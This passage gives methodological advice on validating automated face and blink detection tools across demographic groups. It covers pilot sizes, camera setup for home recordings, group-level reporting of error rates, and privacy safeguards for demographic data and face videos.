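A pilot with people from every group can reveal the worst problems before any data are lost, even if it is too small to measure a gap between groups. If a tool fails completely for one person in ten in some group, a pilot with ten people from that group has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a pilot with 29 has a 95 per cent chance. The pilot should use the real task, since people hold their heads differently when they read, talk or watch a film.

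Lighting and camera position are easier to change than software. A laboratory can light every face from the front, fix the camera's exposure and keep a grey card in the picture. Participants at home need instructions. Eschman and colleagues met each parent online before the session, checked the computer and explained how to set up the camera. They required a webcam at the top centre of the screen, which ruled out tablets.

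The researchers also learned to insist that the child's whole face stay in view. One child whose face was partly out of view had an agreement score of 7.85 per cent, and leaving that child out raised the average score for home recordings from 86 to 91 per cent. A warning during the session would have been better than excluding the child afterwards, because it could have saved the data.

Technical requirements can exclude people too. Eschman and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a webcam and fast internet may keep out low-income and minority families. Nikolov and colleagues mailed the same head cameras to every family in their toddler study. This costs more, but it removes differences in equipment between groups.

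### What to report

Readers can judge a possible bias only if the paper gives them the figures by group. A useful report would include:

- the tool's name, exact version and settings, including every cut-off
- the number of people recorded and excluded in each group, with the reasons, and the share of frames lost among those who stayed
- sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals and the numbers of people and events behind them
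- the coding rules, what the coders could see and know, and how well they agreed for each group
- the main result before and after correction

The version matters because an update can shrink or reverse a gap. Online services may change without notice, so researchers who use one should process all the videos within a short period, with the groups mixed together. If they process one group in March and the other in September, an update in between could create a difference between the groups.

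Validation studies often lack basic information on their participants. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use* (Perez, Garza and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 studies that had checked a measure of screen use against a more objective one. Nineteen gave no figures for race or ethnicity. Most of the 29 were rated fair or poor for quality, though the review used a strict system in which the worst of several scores decides the rating.

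Reporting error rates by group means collecting personal information that many studies would otherwise not need. European Union law places ethnic origin in a special category of data that researchers may use only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Groups can also be too small to give a reliable error rate. Nikolov and colleagues had only one Black infant at eight months, so an error rate for Black infants at that age would have been based on one child.

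Researchers can limit the risk of collecting demographic data by letting participants describe themselves or decline to answer, storing the answers apart from the videos, and combining very small groups in published results. They can also record the physical trait likely to cause the error. For a blink study, the resting eye aspect ratio and whether the person wears glasses are more informative and less sensitive than ethnicity.

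The videos also need protection, because a face identifies a person. The detectors that Nikolov and colleagues tested run on the researcher's own computer, so the recordings don't have to go to an outside company. Somebody still has to watch the recordings to code them by hand, and participants have to agree to that before the study starts. If only half agree, the coded sample is no longer random, and the people who refused may be the ones with dark bedrooms or poor cameras.
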